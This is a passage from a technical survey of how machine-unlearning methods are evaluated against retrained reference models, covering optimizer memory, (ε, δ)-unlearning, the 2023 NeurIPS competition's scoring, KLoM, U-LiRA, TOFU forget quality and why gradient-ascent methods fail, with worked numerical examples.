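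The results for the logistic stream also conflict. In one table, the longer window achieves exact recovery in 55.6% of logistic configurations, the same rate as on the quadratic stream. But according to a figure caption, no method achieved true recovery on the logistic stream, and window replay performed worst.

### Direct and indirect memory

A deleted item can remain in the optimizer in two ways. Stewart calls the curvature pairs computed from it direct memory. Each new event adds a pair and removes the oldest, so direct memory disappears after about τ further updates. Indirect memory is the item's effect on the parameters, which carries over into all later steps and pairs and has no fixed end. Pair drop removes only direct memory. Its median ratio was therefore 0.94 for recent deletions and exactly 1 for random ones, whose pairs had usually been removed already.

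To bound how long the influence lasts, Stewart writes Δ_t for the distance between the unlearned and counterfactual states and derives

Δ_{t+1} ≤ ρΔ_t + η_t ε_t

The proof uses an intermediate state, the one that the unlearned learner's update rule would produce from the counterfactual state. If applying the rule to any two states reduces the distance between them to at most ρ < 1 times its previous value, the unlearned learner's next state is at most ρΔ_t from this intermediate state. The intermediate state is at most η_t ε_t from the counterfactual learner's next state, because both come from the same state and differ only in the update applied. Adding the two distances gives the bound. With an initial Δ = 10, ρ = 0.9 and ηε = 0.1, the bound is about 4.1 after ten events and approaches 1 as events continue.

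The theorem assumes that every loss is strongly convex (its curvature never falls below a fixed positive value) and smooth (its curvature never exceeds another fixed value). It also assumes bounds on the gradients and the estimated inverse Hessians, and it assumes the contraction by ρ rather than proving it. Mokhtari and Ribeiro proved that online L-BFGS converges to the best parameters under strong convexity and suitably shrinking step sizes, but this doesn't imply that every pair of states gets closer at each step.

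Stewart's own measurements cast doubt on the contraction assumption. In a second experiment, the optimizer trained on 300 events and then continued for another 250 without correction, and Stewart fitted an exponential curve to the state error. After the deletion, both learners apply the same rule to the same events, so the term η_t ε_t is zero and the error should shrink at every step. Instead, it grew at first with 20 pairs on the logistic stream and with intermediate memory sizes on the quadratic one. The error later decayed slowly, and generally more slowly with larger memories.

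Temporary growth doesn't rule out eventual forgetting. In the momentum example, the differences in w and m add up to 0.25 after the second event and 0.375 after the third, yet both differences shrink to a quarter of their size over every four events. In the logistic runs with no correction, however, the median cumulative error works out to about 225 per step, while the median error at the end is 1,114, so the error in a typical run was probably still growing after 4,500 events. An optimizer this unstable would amplify any disturbance, whether from a deletion or an inaccurate repair, which may explain many of the huge failures.

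On the quadratic stream, by contrast, the median error with no correction had fallen to 0.000004 by the end, so the repairs could only speed up a recovery that was happening anyway. Stewart acknowledges that the experiments cover only synthetic convex problems and that the theory doesn't extend to general nonconvex training, including neural networks. The benchmark supports the claim that correcting half of the state can make later training worse, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen with Adam, whose memory has a different form.

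### Other comparisons of later training

An earlier study, *Shape of Memory* (Stewart, 2026), used Online Newton Step, an optimizer whose direct memory never expires. It keeps a running matrix, adds the product of each gradient with itself to that matrix, and multiplies each new gradient by the matrix's inverse. In one dimension, suppose the matrix starts at 1 and the gradients are 1, 3 and 1. The matrix is then 12, and the last step has length 1/12. If the event that produced the 3 were removed and the other gradients stayed the same, the matrix would be 3 and the last step would have length 1/3, so the deleted event shortens that step and every later one.

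The experiment had two parameters and 400 rounds, with the ten latest observations deleted at round 200. Measured by regret (total loss compared with that of the best fixed parameters), Online Newton Step recovered almost immediately when the data drifted, while ordinary gradient descent took 78 rounds on average. But Online Newton Step's parameters did not return to the counterfactual path. Stewart also tried shrinking the matrix at deletion and ranked the treatments by how far the learner overshot afterwards. The averages ranged from 1.03 to 1.43, with standard deviations of about 5 to 7 over 20 seeds, so they provide little support for the ranking.

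*Online Learning and Unlearning* (Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal, 2025) turns the comparison of later training into a guarantee that every output after a deletion is statistically hard to distinguish from the output of a learner that skipped the deleted item. Its simplest method uses ordinary gradient descent and does not correct the parameters. The deleted item caused one step of limited size, and each later step multiplies the resulting gap between the two learners by at most γ. When the deletion request arrives, the method adds just enough random noise to hide the remaining gap.

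For strongly convex losses, γ depends on the ratio κ between the largest and smallest curvature:

γ = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1)

With κ = 3, the gap halves at every step, and about a thousandth of it remains after ten steps. With κ = 100, about 14% remains after a hundred steps. If the losses are convex but not strongly convex, γ is 1, and taking more steps doesn't reduce the noise required.

Hu and colleagues require each update to depend only on the previous parameters and the current loss. Momentum and L-BFGS violate this condition. Treating the parameters and the optimizer's memory as one combined state restores the condition, but the combined state then has to contract. Stewart assumed that it does, and the experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

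The optimizer's memory doesn't have to match if the developer publishes the parameters, deletes that memory and never resumes training, because the memory then can't affect anyone. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) defines a weaker standard that applies only to what the developer publishes, and a stronger one, "perfect" unlearning, that applies to everything the algorithm saves.

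Neel and colleagues' methods take a few gradient steps after each deletion and then add noise. Under the weaker standard, the developer can keep the parameters from before the noise secret and start the next update from them, while the perfect standard requires starting from the noisy parameters. For smooth, strongly convex losses, this requirement increases the number of gradient steps for the i-th update by a factor of only about log i. Without strong convexity, they found no version that meets the perfect standard with useful settings.

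Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, also include everything the system stores, but they use a looser reference. Suppose a program trains on 100 records drawn at random from a large dataset and discards the rest. If someone deletes one of the 100, the paper's definition allows retraining on the other 99, although a fresh run would have drawn 100 new records. Someone who breaks into the system afterwards finds nothing that depends on the deleted record. Chourasia and Shah are stricter and ask that deletion methods keep no hidden state that earlier deleted records may have influenced.

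Later training can reveal a difference between models even without optimizer memory. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that language models tend to recover forgotten content when fine-tuned on harmless data after unlearning. Ideally, a retrained model would not recover it, because it never learned the content. Such a test starts both models with a fresh optimizer, so any difference in what they relearn must come from their parameters.

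## Comparing outputs with many retrained models

Counterfactual replay with recorded seeds produces one reference model. Retraining from scratch with a new seed would produce a different model, equally free of the deleted data. An approximate method can therefore produce models that differ greatly from the replayed one but are still indistinguishable from retrained models. To test whether it does, researchers retrain many models without the deleted data, using different seeds, and compare them with many models produced by the approximate method.

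### Why one replay can mislead

Training can amplify tiny differences. Suppose a model has one parameter w and the loss ¼(w² − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1 and at w = −1. The gradient is w³ − w, so with a learning rate of 0.5, each step multiplies a small w by about 1.5. After 20 steps, a run that starts at 0.001 is practically at 1, while a run that starts at −0.001 is practically at −1.

If the seed makes these two starting points equally likely, retraining ends at 1 half the time and at −1 half the time. Suppose the replay ended at 1. A method whose outputs had the same distribution as retraining would still end 2 away from the replay in half of its runs. A method that always returned 1 would match the replay exactly, but it would never return −1, where half of all retrained models end.

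Another weakness of distances between parameters is that swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not what the network computes. Let r(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The function 1·r(2x) + 3·r(4x) is the same as 3·r(4x) + 1·r(2x), but the parameter lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 1, 2) are 4 apart. Triantafillou and colleagues give this symmetry as a reason to distrust such distances, and add that even a different order of minibatches may lead to different weights.

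Abdullah X's comparison of replay programs suggests that a language model is similarly sensitive. Dropping the rows of 20 deleted passages, instead of filling them with dummy data, moved the final model about as far as regrouping all the batches did.

### Deletion as a property of distributions

As before, A(D) is the model trained on a dataset D, and A(D \ S) is the model retrained without the forget set S. U is the unlearning method. Exact deletion means that U(A(D), S) has the same probability distribution as A(D \ S) for every S. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) credits this definition to Ginart and colleagues (2019).

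The usual relaxation allows a limited mismatch. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if every set R of possible models satisfies

Pr[U(A(D), S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R] + δ

and also satisfies the inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. With ε = δ = 0, this is exact deletion. Georgiev and colleagues take this version from Neel and colleagues, and its form comes from differential privacy, a standard for limiting what a published result can reveal about any one record.

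In the three-model example from the discussion of coupling, removing the record lowered the probability of model A from 50% to 40% and raised that of model C from 20% to 30%. If the developer ignores the deletion request, the largest ratio between corresponding probabilities is 30/20 = 1.5, so the definition holds with δ = 0 and ε = ln 1.5, about 0.41. It also holds with ε = 0 and δ = 0.1, because the probability of any set of models changes by at most ten percentage points.

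A small δ can allow rare but complete failures. Suppose a method samples exactly from the distribution of retrained models 99 times out of 100, and the remaining time returns a model that recites the deleted text. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. A reported ε therefore means little unless δ is reported too.

Researchers also disagree about which cases the definition must cover. Georgiev and colleagues require it to hold for every forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues fix one dataset and one forget set, which they describe as a weaker notion that fits what a competition can test. Sekhari and colleagues, in *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021), change the reference itself. They train without the forget set and then run the unlearning method on that model with an empty deletion request. A method that always returns the same fixed model is exact by that definition,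 because its output is the same whether or not training included the forget set. Retraining would never produce such a model, so their standard needs a separate requirement on accuracy.

### Estimating ε by guessing

When models have millions of parameters, nobody can check the inequality for every set R of them. But any rule for guessing whether a model came from unlearning or retraining tests one such set, and researchers can measure how well the rule works.

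Suppose an attacker receives a model and guesses whether it is retrained or unlearned. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that the attacker calls retrained. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that the attacker calls unlearned. Let R be the set of models that the attacker would call retrained. A retrained model falls in R with probability 1 − FNR and an unlearned one with probability FPR, so the definition requires

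1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Solving for ε gives a lower limit, and applying the same argument to the models outside R gives another. The estimate is the larger of the two:

ε̂ = max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }

For example, if FPR is 0.1, FNR is 0.2 and δ is 0, the first term is ln(0.9/0.2) = ln 4.5, about 1.50, and the second is ln(0.8/0.1) = ln 8, about 2.08. The estimate is the larger term, 2.08. The 8 means that this attacker is eight times as likely to call a model retrained when it was retrained (80%) as when it was unlearned (10%).

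A weak attack gives a low estimate of ε even when the deletion was poor. The estimate is therefore only a lower bound on the true ε, apart from sampling error, and an evaluator has to look for the strongest attack available.

### The 2023 competition

The NeurIPS competition of 2023, in which 1,121 teams tried to delete photographs from an age-guessing model, applied this idea on a large scale. The forget set held about 2% of the training images, and the organisers placed all of a person's photographs either in it or in the retain set. A method could take roughly a fifth of the time that retraining would need. Triantafillou and colleagues scored each method as follows:

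1. Train N models on the retain set with different seeds, and produce N unlearned models with the method.
2. Show one forget example to all the models and record the probability p that each gives to the right age group. Convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 1: a p of 0.99 becomes 4.6 and a p of 0.999 becomes 6.9.
3. Try many guessing rules on these numbers. Some rules use one threshold and assign everything above it to the group with the larger median. Others use two and assign everything between them to the more sharply peaked group.
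4. Calculate ε for each rule and keep the largest value.
5. Repeat for every forget example and combine the results.

Rules with two thresholds matter because an unlearning method can match the retrained models' average output but not the spread of their outputs. Suppose the retrained models' numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 10, while the unlearned models' numbers all lie between 4 and 6, with the same median of 5. A single threshold at 5 does no better than random guessing. A rule that labels a model as unlearned when its number is between 4 and 6 identifies every unlearned model and mislabels only a fifth of the retrained ones.

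The organisers halved an example's points for each additional 0.5 of ε, so an example with an ε of 2.08 earns a sixteenth of what an example with an ε below 0.5 earns. They averaged the points over the forget set and multiplied the average by two ratios of the unlearned models' accuracy to the retrained models' accuracy, one for retained images and one for test images. These ratios lower the score of a method that forgets by damaging the model.

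If a rule separated the two groups perfectly, the organisers set ε to infinity. If only one of the error rates was zero, they discarded the rule because they assumed that more models would have produced a few errors. With N models, the smallest remaining error rate is 1/N, so no finite estimate can exceed ln N, which is about 6.2 for 512 models. Above that value, the method cannot distinguish bad deletion from very bad deletion.

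For the live competition, the organisers produced all 512 of a method's unlearned models from the same original model and compared them with 512 retrained models. Their later analysis used 1,024 of each, repeated the estimate 20 times to obtain confidence intervals, and compared four ways of supplying the models.

| Setup | Original models trained | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| New models for every estimate | 20,480 | 20,480 |
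| Random draws from a fixed pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Same models for every estimate | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| One original model, same retrained models | 1 | 1,024 |

The leading methods ranked in the same order in the first three setups. The last setup, which the competition had used, gave too low a score to a leading method that adds no random noise. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that when this method's outputs all came from one starting point, they covered too little of the range of retrained models. The order also stayed the same when the thresholds were chosen on one set of models and tested on another, and when fewer models were used for testing.

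These checks suggest that a thousand models of each kind can rank methods about as well as twenty thousand. However, they used only one dataset of faces and one network design, and the individual values of ε may be inaccurate even if the ranking is stable. Even the smaller setups require far more training than the single retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that this would defeat the purpose if a developer had to repeat the evaluation for each deletion request. Evaluating a method once is worthwhile only if its performance carries over to new forget sets.

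The accuracy gap is the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. It takes much less computation to measure, but it was a poor substitute for the full evaluation, where several methods with similar gaps had very different scores. Accuracy measures only whether the most likely answer is right, so it misses changes in confidence and in how much the outputs vary from model to model.

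### KLoM and U-LiRA

The competition compared outputs only on the forget set and used accuracy to check the rest. Georgiev and colleagues propose a score that treats all examples in the same way. It is called KLoM, for KL divergence of margins. A margin measures how far a model's score for the right class exceeds its scores for the other classes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. For two histograms whose bins hold shares p_b and q_b, it is

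Σ_b p_b · ln(p_b / q_b)

If the retrained models split evenly between two bins and the unlearned models split 75% to 25%, the divergence is about 0.14. It is zero only when the histograms are identical.

Georgiev and colleagues train 100 models on the retain set. They train another 100 on all the data and apply the unlearning method to each. For every example, they calculate one margin per model, cut off values below −100 or above 100, sort the 200 margins into 20 bins, and compute the divergence of the unlearned histogram from the retrained one. They do this for examples from the forget set, the retain set and a validation set that no model trained on. They report the 95th percentile as well as the average because a method can have a good average despite failing severely on a few examples.

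An empty bin would put a zero in the denominator, so KLoM uses 0.00001 instead. If all the retrained models fall in one bin and all the unlearned models in another, the score is ln 100,000, about 11.5, which is why KLoM scores stop near 12. The bins can also hide differences between models whose margins fall in the same bin. If 20 bins evenly divide the range from −100 to 100, each is 10 units wide, so two groups of models whose margins differ by several units can score zero.

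U-LiRA, which Hayes and colleagues proposed in 2024, tests unlearning with a simulated attack. The attacker sees an unlearned model's output on an example and guesses whether the model trained on the example and then unlearned it, or never trained on it. To prepare, the attacker fits one bell curve to outputs from each situation. After perfect deletion, the guesses should be right 50% of the time.

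But a ruined model can also reduce the attacker's accuracy to 50%. Georgiev and colleagues imagine a method that turns every model into one whose margin is 7 on every example. The attacker learns that unlearned examples have a margin of 7, so it calls every example unlearned. It is right for all the unlearned examples and wrong for all the others, which averages to 50%. On CIFAR-10, they brought U-LiRA close to its ideal score just by unlearning so aggressively that validation accuracy fell by 20%. KLoM would penalise both models, because neither behaves like a retrained model.

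Unlike KLoM, U-LiRA needs no bins and evaluates individual models rather than only the method as a whole. But it assumes that the outputs follow bell curves, which Georgiev and colleagues found reasonable but imperfect. It also requires about 2,000 unlearning runs, compared with about 100 for KLoM. Its efficient version uses random forget sets, but a real request may cover a coherent group, such as all the pictures of one person, which KLoM can test directly.

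### What a perfect method would score

With a finite number of models, even perfect deletion doesn't get a perfect score, because two groups of retrained models that differ only in their seeds will have slightly different histograms. Evaluators therefore need a baseline, which they get by retraining a second, independent group of models and scoring it against the first as if an unlearning method had produced it. A method that reaches the same score has done as well as the test can detect. Georgiev and colleagues include full retraining among the procedures they score.

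The baseline for KLoM depends strongly on the number of models. Suppose every model, retrained or unlearned, has a 95% chance of falling in one bin and a 5% chance of falling in another. The average score is below 0.02 with 100 models of each kind, but about 0.29 with 10 of each.

Most of the increase comes from the filler value for empty bins. If one of 10 retrained models falls in a bin with no unlearned models, and all the others share a bin, the score is 0.83. If the stray model is an unlearned one instead, the score is 0.11, because KL divergence is asymmetric. Averaging over thousands of examples reduces only some of the noise, because all the examples depend on the same few models, and it doesn't remove the upward bias.

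Estimates of ε have a similar bias because the evaluator keeps the strongest of many attacks. Suppose that four of 512 retrained models and one of 512 unlearned models lie above a certain threshold. The ratio is 4 to 1, so the estimate is at least ln 4, about 1.39. Even if the deletion is perfect, so that both groups have the same distribution, chance produces an imbalance at least this large for about a third of the examples or more, provided the search extends that far into the tails. Each of those examples would earn at most a quarter of the full points.

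Triantafillou and colleagues observed part of this effect. When they chose the thresholds on one set of models and tested them on another, the methods' scores improved somewhat. Using separate models removes the advantage of choosing a rule after seeing the results, but an evaluator still needs the baseline to know what score retraining should get.

### How the choice of reference affects the score

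The evaluator also chooses how to train the reference models. Georgiev and colleagues usually use the original training program, but their definition of KLoM allows any distribution of useful models that doesn't depend on the forget set. The reference models could come from another learning algorithm, or each could be an ensemble. This flexibility makes sense if the aim is a model free of the deleted data, but the same unlearned models can get quite different scores depending on the reference models.

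Suppose two groups of models are retrained without a deleted picture. Ordinary retraining gives the picture a margin of about 2, while retraining with another optimizer gives it about 1. An unlearning method that reliably produces a margin of 1 matches the second group but not the first.

This problem arises in an experiment in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025). The paper studies SAM (sharpness-aware minimization), an optimizer that calculates each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. SAM favours solutions where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. Tang and Khanna trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100 with SAM or ordinary SGD, then unlearned with either optimizer by raising the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The reference models were always retrained with SGD.

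The next table gives their mean KLoM scores. The overall average covers three forget sets that the original models had memorised to different degrees, and weights forgotten, retained and test images equally. The last column covers only the forgotten images in the moderately memorised set.

| Original training | Unlearning | Overall average | Forgotten images, moderate memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
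| SGD | SGD | 0.0973 | 0.1221 |
| SGD | SAM | 0.0827 | 0.1589 |
| SAM | SGD | 0.1007 | 0.1513 |
| SAM | SAM | 0.0891 | 0.2457 |

Exact deletion from a model trained with SAM would mean retraining with SAM. The retrained model would probably not score zero here, because the reference group used SGD. Tang and Khanna acknowledge that an SGD reference doesn't favour SAM. But with only this reference, we can't tell how much of the 0.2457 comes from incomplete deletion and how much from the difference between optimizers. Scoring SAM-retrained models against SGD-retrained ones would measure the effect of the optimizer difference.

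The overall averages are also hard to interpret. Unlearning with SAM improves them mainly by reducing the distance on the retained and test images, while the distance on the moderately memorised forget set grows. The study used 10 models of each kind and 10 bins. If it kept Georgiev and colleagues' filler value, one stray retrained model in every 57 examples would raise the average by 0.0146, the whole gap between the first two rows. A baseline from a second group of SGD-retrained models would show whether a gap of that size is meaningful.

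### Forget quality in language models

Few researchers can afford to retrain a language model a hundred times, so tests usually compare one unlearned model with one reference model across many questions. The best-known example is TOFU (Maini et al., 2024), which contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn the answers only from this dataset. A developer fine-tunes a language model on all the questions and answers, then tries to remove what it learned about some of the authors. The reference model is fine-tuned only on the questions and answers about the remaining authors.

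For each deleted question, the evaluator calculates a truth ratio. This is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right answer, with both adjusted for length. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the paraphrase gets 0.4, the ratio is 0.25. A model that never learned the fact should give a ratio closer to 1.

Forget quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the reference model's. For every possible value, the test compares the shares of the two models' ratios that lie below it. The largest difference between these shares is D, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A higher forget quality is therefore better.

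| Questions per model | D | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.0000002 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The last two rows show a weakness of the score, which depends on the number of questions as well as the difference between the models. The same difference of 0.20 is overwhelming evidence against a method when the test has 400 questions, but no evidence when it has 40. A high forget quality may therefore mean that the models are close or that the test was too small to tell them apart.

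The test also pools truth ratios across questions. Suppose the reference model's truth ratios for two questions are 0.2 and 0.8, and the unlearned model's are 0.8 and 0.2. The pooled distributions are identical, so D is zero, even though the models differ by 0.6 on each question. KLoM and the competition's ε avoid this by comparing models on one example at a time. Forget quality also compares only one unlearned model with one reference model, so its p-value doesn't account for how much the truth ratios would change with another seed.

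### An exact deletion without a matched reference

Abdullah X's replay of Llama 3.2 1B without 400 of the TOFU examples shows how much an evaluation of unlearning depends on the reference model. The deletion is exact by the standard of slot-preserving replay, so a poor score on a behavioural test cannot mean that the replay was inaccurate.

Abdullah X ran the replayed model through OpenUnlearning, a standard collection of unlearning methods and tests. OpenUnlearning's reference for this deletion is an official model called retain90, trained on the 90% of TOFU that remains after the deletion. Because retain90 comes from a different training run, it may differ from the replayed model for reasons unrelated to the deleted questions. Abdullah X therefore presents the scores only as a description of the models and draws no conclusion about how deletion affects behaviour.

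Suppose the replayed model answered the deleted questions almost exactly as the original model did, and failed the test against retain90. If an approximate method had produced this result, most readers would conclude that it had deleted nothing. Replay leaves the deleted data out of training, so the result would need another explanation. The original model may have learned little about the individual authors, and so had little to lose. Training on the remaining 3,600 examples may have taught the dataset's style of answering, which could also affect the truth ratios for deleted questions. Or the replay and retain90 training runs may have differed so much that their models would disagree on any set of questions.

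Three further comparisons would help to distinguish these explanations.

| Comparison | Use |
|---|---|
| Llama before it trained on TOFU | shows how much the fine-tuning changed the truth ratios |
| A model trained on the 3,600 retained examples with the same local program | removes the differences between Abdullah X's training and that of retain90 |
| Several such models with different seeds | shows how large a D to expect between models that never saw the deleted questions |

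Abdullah X gives the lack of the first two as its reason for drawing no causal conclusion. The third would provide the same kind of baseline that KLoM needs. If two models trained on the retained examples regularly differed by D = 0.20, a failure by that margin would not show whether deletion had worked.

Some researchers now publish matched models so that others don't have to train them. Hubble, a collection that Wei and colleagues released in 2025 for studying memorisation, contains pairs of language models with one billion or eight billion parameters. In each pair, one model was trained on an ordinary collection of English text, and the other was trained in the same way but with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted. Researchers trying to delete the inserted text from the second model can use the first as a reference.

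Such a pair removes the mismatch that makes the retain90 comparison hard to interpret. However, it covers only deletions of the inserted text, and a single reference model can't be used to measure the variation between seeds.

### Tests without a retrained model

Many evaluators have no retrained model. A common test that doesn't need one compares the unlearned model's losses on the forget set with its losses on test examples. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a version that trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets of losses apart. If the model no longer depends on the forgotten examples, their losses should look like those of any other unseen examples, and the classifier should be right half the time.

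This works only if the forget set and the test set contain the same kinds of examples. In the competition, the test photographs covered ten age groups, but the forget set covered only two, and nearly all its photographs came from the most common group. Even a retrained model might have lower losses on that group, so a classifier could tell the two sets apart even though the deleted photographs had not influenced the model. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore compared the classifier's accuracy on the unlearned model with its accuracy on retrained models, which again required retraining. Even with 500 models of each kind, the confidence intervals were too wide to draw strong conclusions about how this test relates to the competition's score.

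Another test measures how quickly a model relearns the forget set. Fast relearning suggests that the model retained something from those examples, but a capable model can also learn an easy example quickly the first time. Unless the result is extreme, the test is therefore informative only when compared with a model that never trained on the forget set.

If deletion is meant to repair a particular fault, evaluators can often measure the fault directly. For example, if someone mislabelled many cats as dogs in the training data, the developer can delete those examples and then count how often the model still confuses the two animals. This is a sensible measure of the repair, but training on more correctly labelled cats could also reduce the confusion without removing the influence of the bad examples.

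The same difficulty arises when comparing internal representations. A network converts each picture into a list of numbers, its features, before assigning a class. Tang and Khanna measure how entangled the features of forgotten and retained pictures are. One of their scores adds the variances within the two groups and divides the total by the sum of the squared distances of the group averages from the overall average. Suppose a single feature has values 0 and 2 for two retained pictures and 4 and 6 for two forgotten ones. Each group has a variance of 1, and the group averages of 1 and 5 are each 2 away from the overall average of 3, so the score is 2/8 = 0.25. If the forgotten pictures instead have values 10 and 12, the score falls to 2/50 = 0.04.

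Tang and Khanna treat lower entanglement as better, but a retrained model would probably still place a forgotten picture of a cat among the retained cats. Pushing the forgotten pictures far from the retained ones would then lower the entanglement while making the model less like a retrained one. The 77% that Gao and colleagues measured for a class their models never trained on raises the same problem. Without at least a few retrained models, an evaluator can measure the features precisely but can't know what values to aim for.

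## How approximate methods fare against the reference

Approximate methods differ in how much of the training history they use. Those that need the least compute use only the final parameters and the deleted examples. Others first estimate how the model's outputs depend on its training data, or return to an earlier checkpoint.

### Working from the final model

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set. The program computes the gradient of the loss on the deleted examples and moves the parameters in the direction that raises this loss:

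w_{t+1} = w_t + η · g_t

In the toy model with the history 2, 10, 4, training ends at w = 4.75, and counterfactual replay without the 10 ends at 2.5. Gradient ascent on the 10, with a learning rate of 0.1, increases the distance between w and 10 by a tenth at every step. w passes the reference value of 2.5 between the third step, when it is 3.01, and the fourth, when it is 2.31. After ten steps it is −3.6.

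Nothing makes the program stop near 2.5, because it isn't given the loss the reference model would have on the 10. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. The right loss also differs from example to example. When they ran SCRUB, a popular method that combines ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set, the model's outputs on some deleted pictures reached those of the retrained models early and then overshot them, while its outputs on others were still approaching.

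A method also fails at deletion if it pushes the loss on the deleted data too high. Under (ε, δ)-unlearning with δ = 0, a method's average error on a deleted example can be at most e^ε times the average error of retrained models. If retrained models average 0.1 and a developer requires 0.5, ε must be at least ln 5, about 1.61. Polat and colleagues use bounds of this kind to show when requiring high error on the deleted data conflicts with guaranteeing equivalence to retraining.

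Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a common method for language models, slows the ascent down as it proceeds. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a deleted answer, divided by the probability that the model gave it before unlearning. NPO minimises

(2/β) · ln(1 + r^β)

The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1. With β = 0.5, the multiplier falls to 0.18 once the answer is a hundred times less likely. This slowdown makes the model less likely to collapse, but it depends on the distance from the original model, so NPO gives no better indication of when to stop than gradient ascent does. SimNPO, a simpler variant, removes the comparison with the original model.

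*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient ascent and descent-ascent with retraining, using small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Descent-ascent alternates gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. The comparison used KLoM, the distance between the output distributions of unlearned and retrained models, computed from 100 models of each kind. Across many learning rates and durations, most runs either stayed close to the original model or badly damaged it.

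A few runs did seem to work. With ten random pictures to delete, some settings of gradient ascent brought the model close to a retrained one without breaking it. But the researchers could identify those settings only by computing KLoM, which requires the retrained models. Choosing the best of many runs this way makes a method look better than it would in practice, because a developer wouldn't have that information. On another forget set, containing 0.2% of the data, some descent-ascent runs improved the score using about 25% of the compute needed for retraining. On a set of especially influential pictures, no run showed any sign of success.

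Part of their explanation is that the forget set and the retain set usually resemble each other. If the forget set F is a random sample, its examples are to a retrained model just like test examples. The paper bounds the chance that the model's accuracies on the two differ by ε or more:

2 · exp(−2|F|ε²)

If 1,000 pictures are deleted at random, the chance that a retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its expected test accuracy by more than five percentage points is at most about 1.3%. A retrained model that gets 90% of the test pictures right will therefore almost certainly get between 85% and 95% of the deleted ones right. An unlearning method that lowers accuracy on the deleted pictures to 50% has moved away from the reference.

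Descent-ascent can do worse than leaving the model alone. Suppose that every example, deleted or retained, is a copy of the same point with loss e^(−w), and that training adds a penalty of 0.05w². Training on all the copies and retraining on only the retained ones both end at w = 1.75, because the average loss is the same. Descent-ascent subtracts the average loss on the deleted copies from the average loss on the retained ones. These cancel, so only the penalty remains and w falls to 0. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that in a wider range of cases the descent-ascent solution and the retrained model lie on opposite sides of the original model, so every step makes the result worse.

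Further training on the retain set may not repair the damage. In another of their examples, a small classifier has to separate these points:

| Position | Label | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | negative | 5 |
| 1 | positive | 4 |
| 3 | negative | 1 |
| 4 | positive | 4 |

The request is to delete two of the copies at 4. A retrained model still does best by misclassifying the single negative point and getting the other 11 remaining examples right. In descent-ascent, the two deleted copies cancel the two retained ones, so position 4 no longer affects the result. The method then produces a boundary that gets the other ten examples right but misclassifies both retained copies. That boundary is a local minimum, and ordinary training may not escape it.

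*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) finds the same kind of damage in linear regression, where ascent on a deleted point raises the loss on a retained point roughly in proportion to the square of the overlap between their inputs. Overall accuracy can hide such changes. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examines the models that lie on a straight line in parameter space between a retrained model and an unlearned one. For most methods, measures of forgetting did not change smoothly along that line, even when the retrained and unlearned models were about equally useful.

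### Does the order of training make the target impossible?

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that finding a stopping point is not the only problem. They call a method local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set. They claim that when a model was trained in stages, no local method that ignores the order of training can always match retraining.

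The theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than examples. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, the other on B and then on A. At each stage, a penalty keeps the parameters close to their previous values. Both models then undergo the same gradient ascent on k deleted examples, whose inputs form the matrix X. If Δ_t is the difference between the two models' parameters after t steps, then

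Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ_0, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

The labels of the deleted examples drop out, because both models use the same ones. The part of the difference that lies in the directions of the deleted inputs grows at every step, and the rest stays as it was. After enough steps, the average squared difference between the models' predictions on m test examples is at least

(σ²‖PΔ_0‖² / 4m) · (1 + ρ)^{2t}

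Here PΔ_0 is the growing part of the initial difference, the positive number ρ measures how strongly the ascent stretches it, and σ measures how much of it is detectable on the test examples. The proof assumes that the data come from continuous distributions, that the deleted inputs are linearly independent, and that there are at least as many test examples as deleted ones. The deleted examples don't have to belong to A or B. Yu and colleagues conclude that the two models cannot both stay close to a single retrained model.

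This conclusion assumes a single retrained model, which some learning algorithms do produce. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) trains only a final linear layer, which depends on the data through two sums, so the order of the data makes no difference. In the theorem, however, the models are trained in stages, so the order matters. If the replay preserves that order, the first model's reference is trained on A and then B, and the second's on B and then A, so the two unlearned models can differ and both be correct.

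The theorem still rules out long runs of gradient ascent under this definition. The distance between the two references is fixed, while the distance between the unlearned models grows without limit, so at least one model must eventually be far from its reference. But long runs fail with a single history too, as the toy model showed. The theorem doesn't rule out a short run with a well-chosen stopping point for each history.

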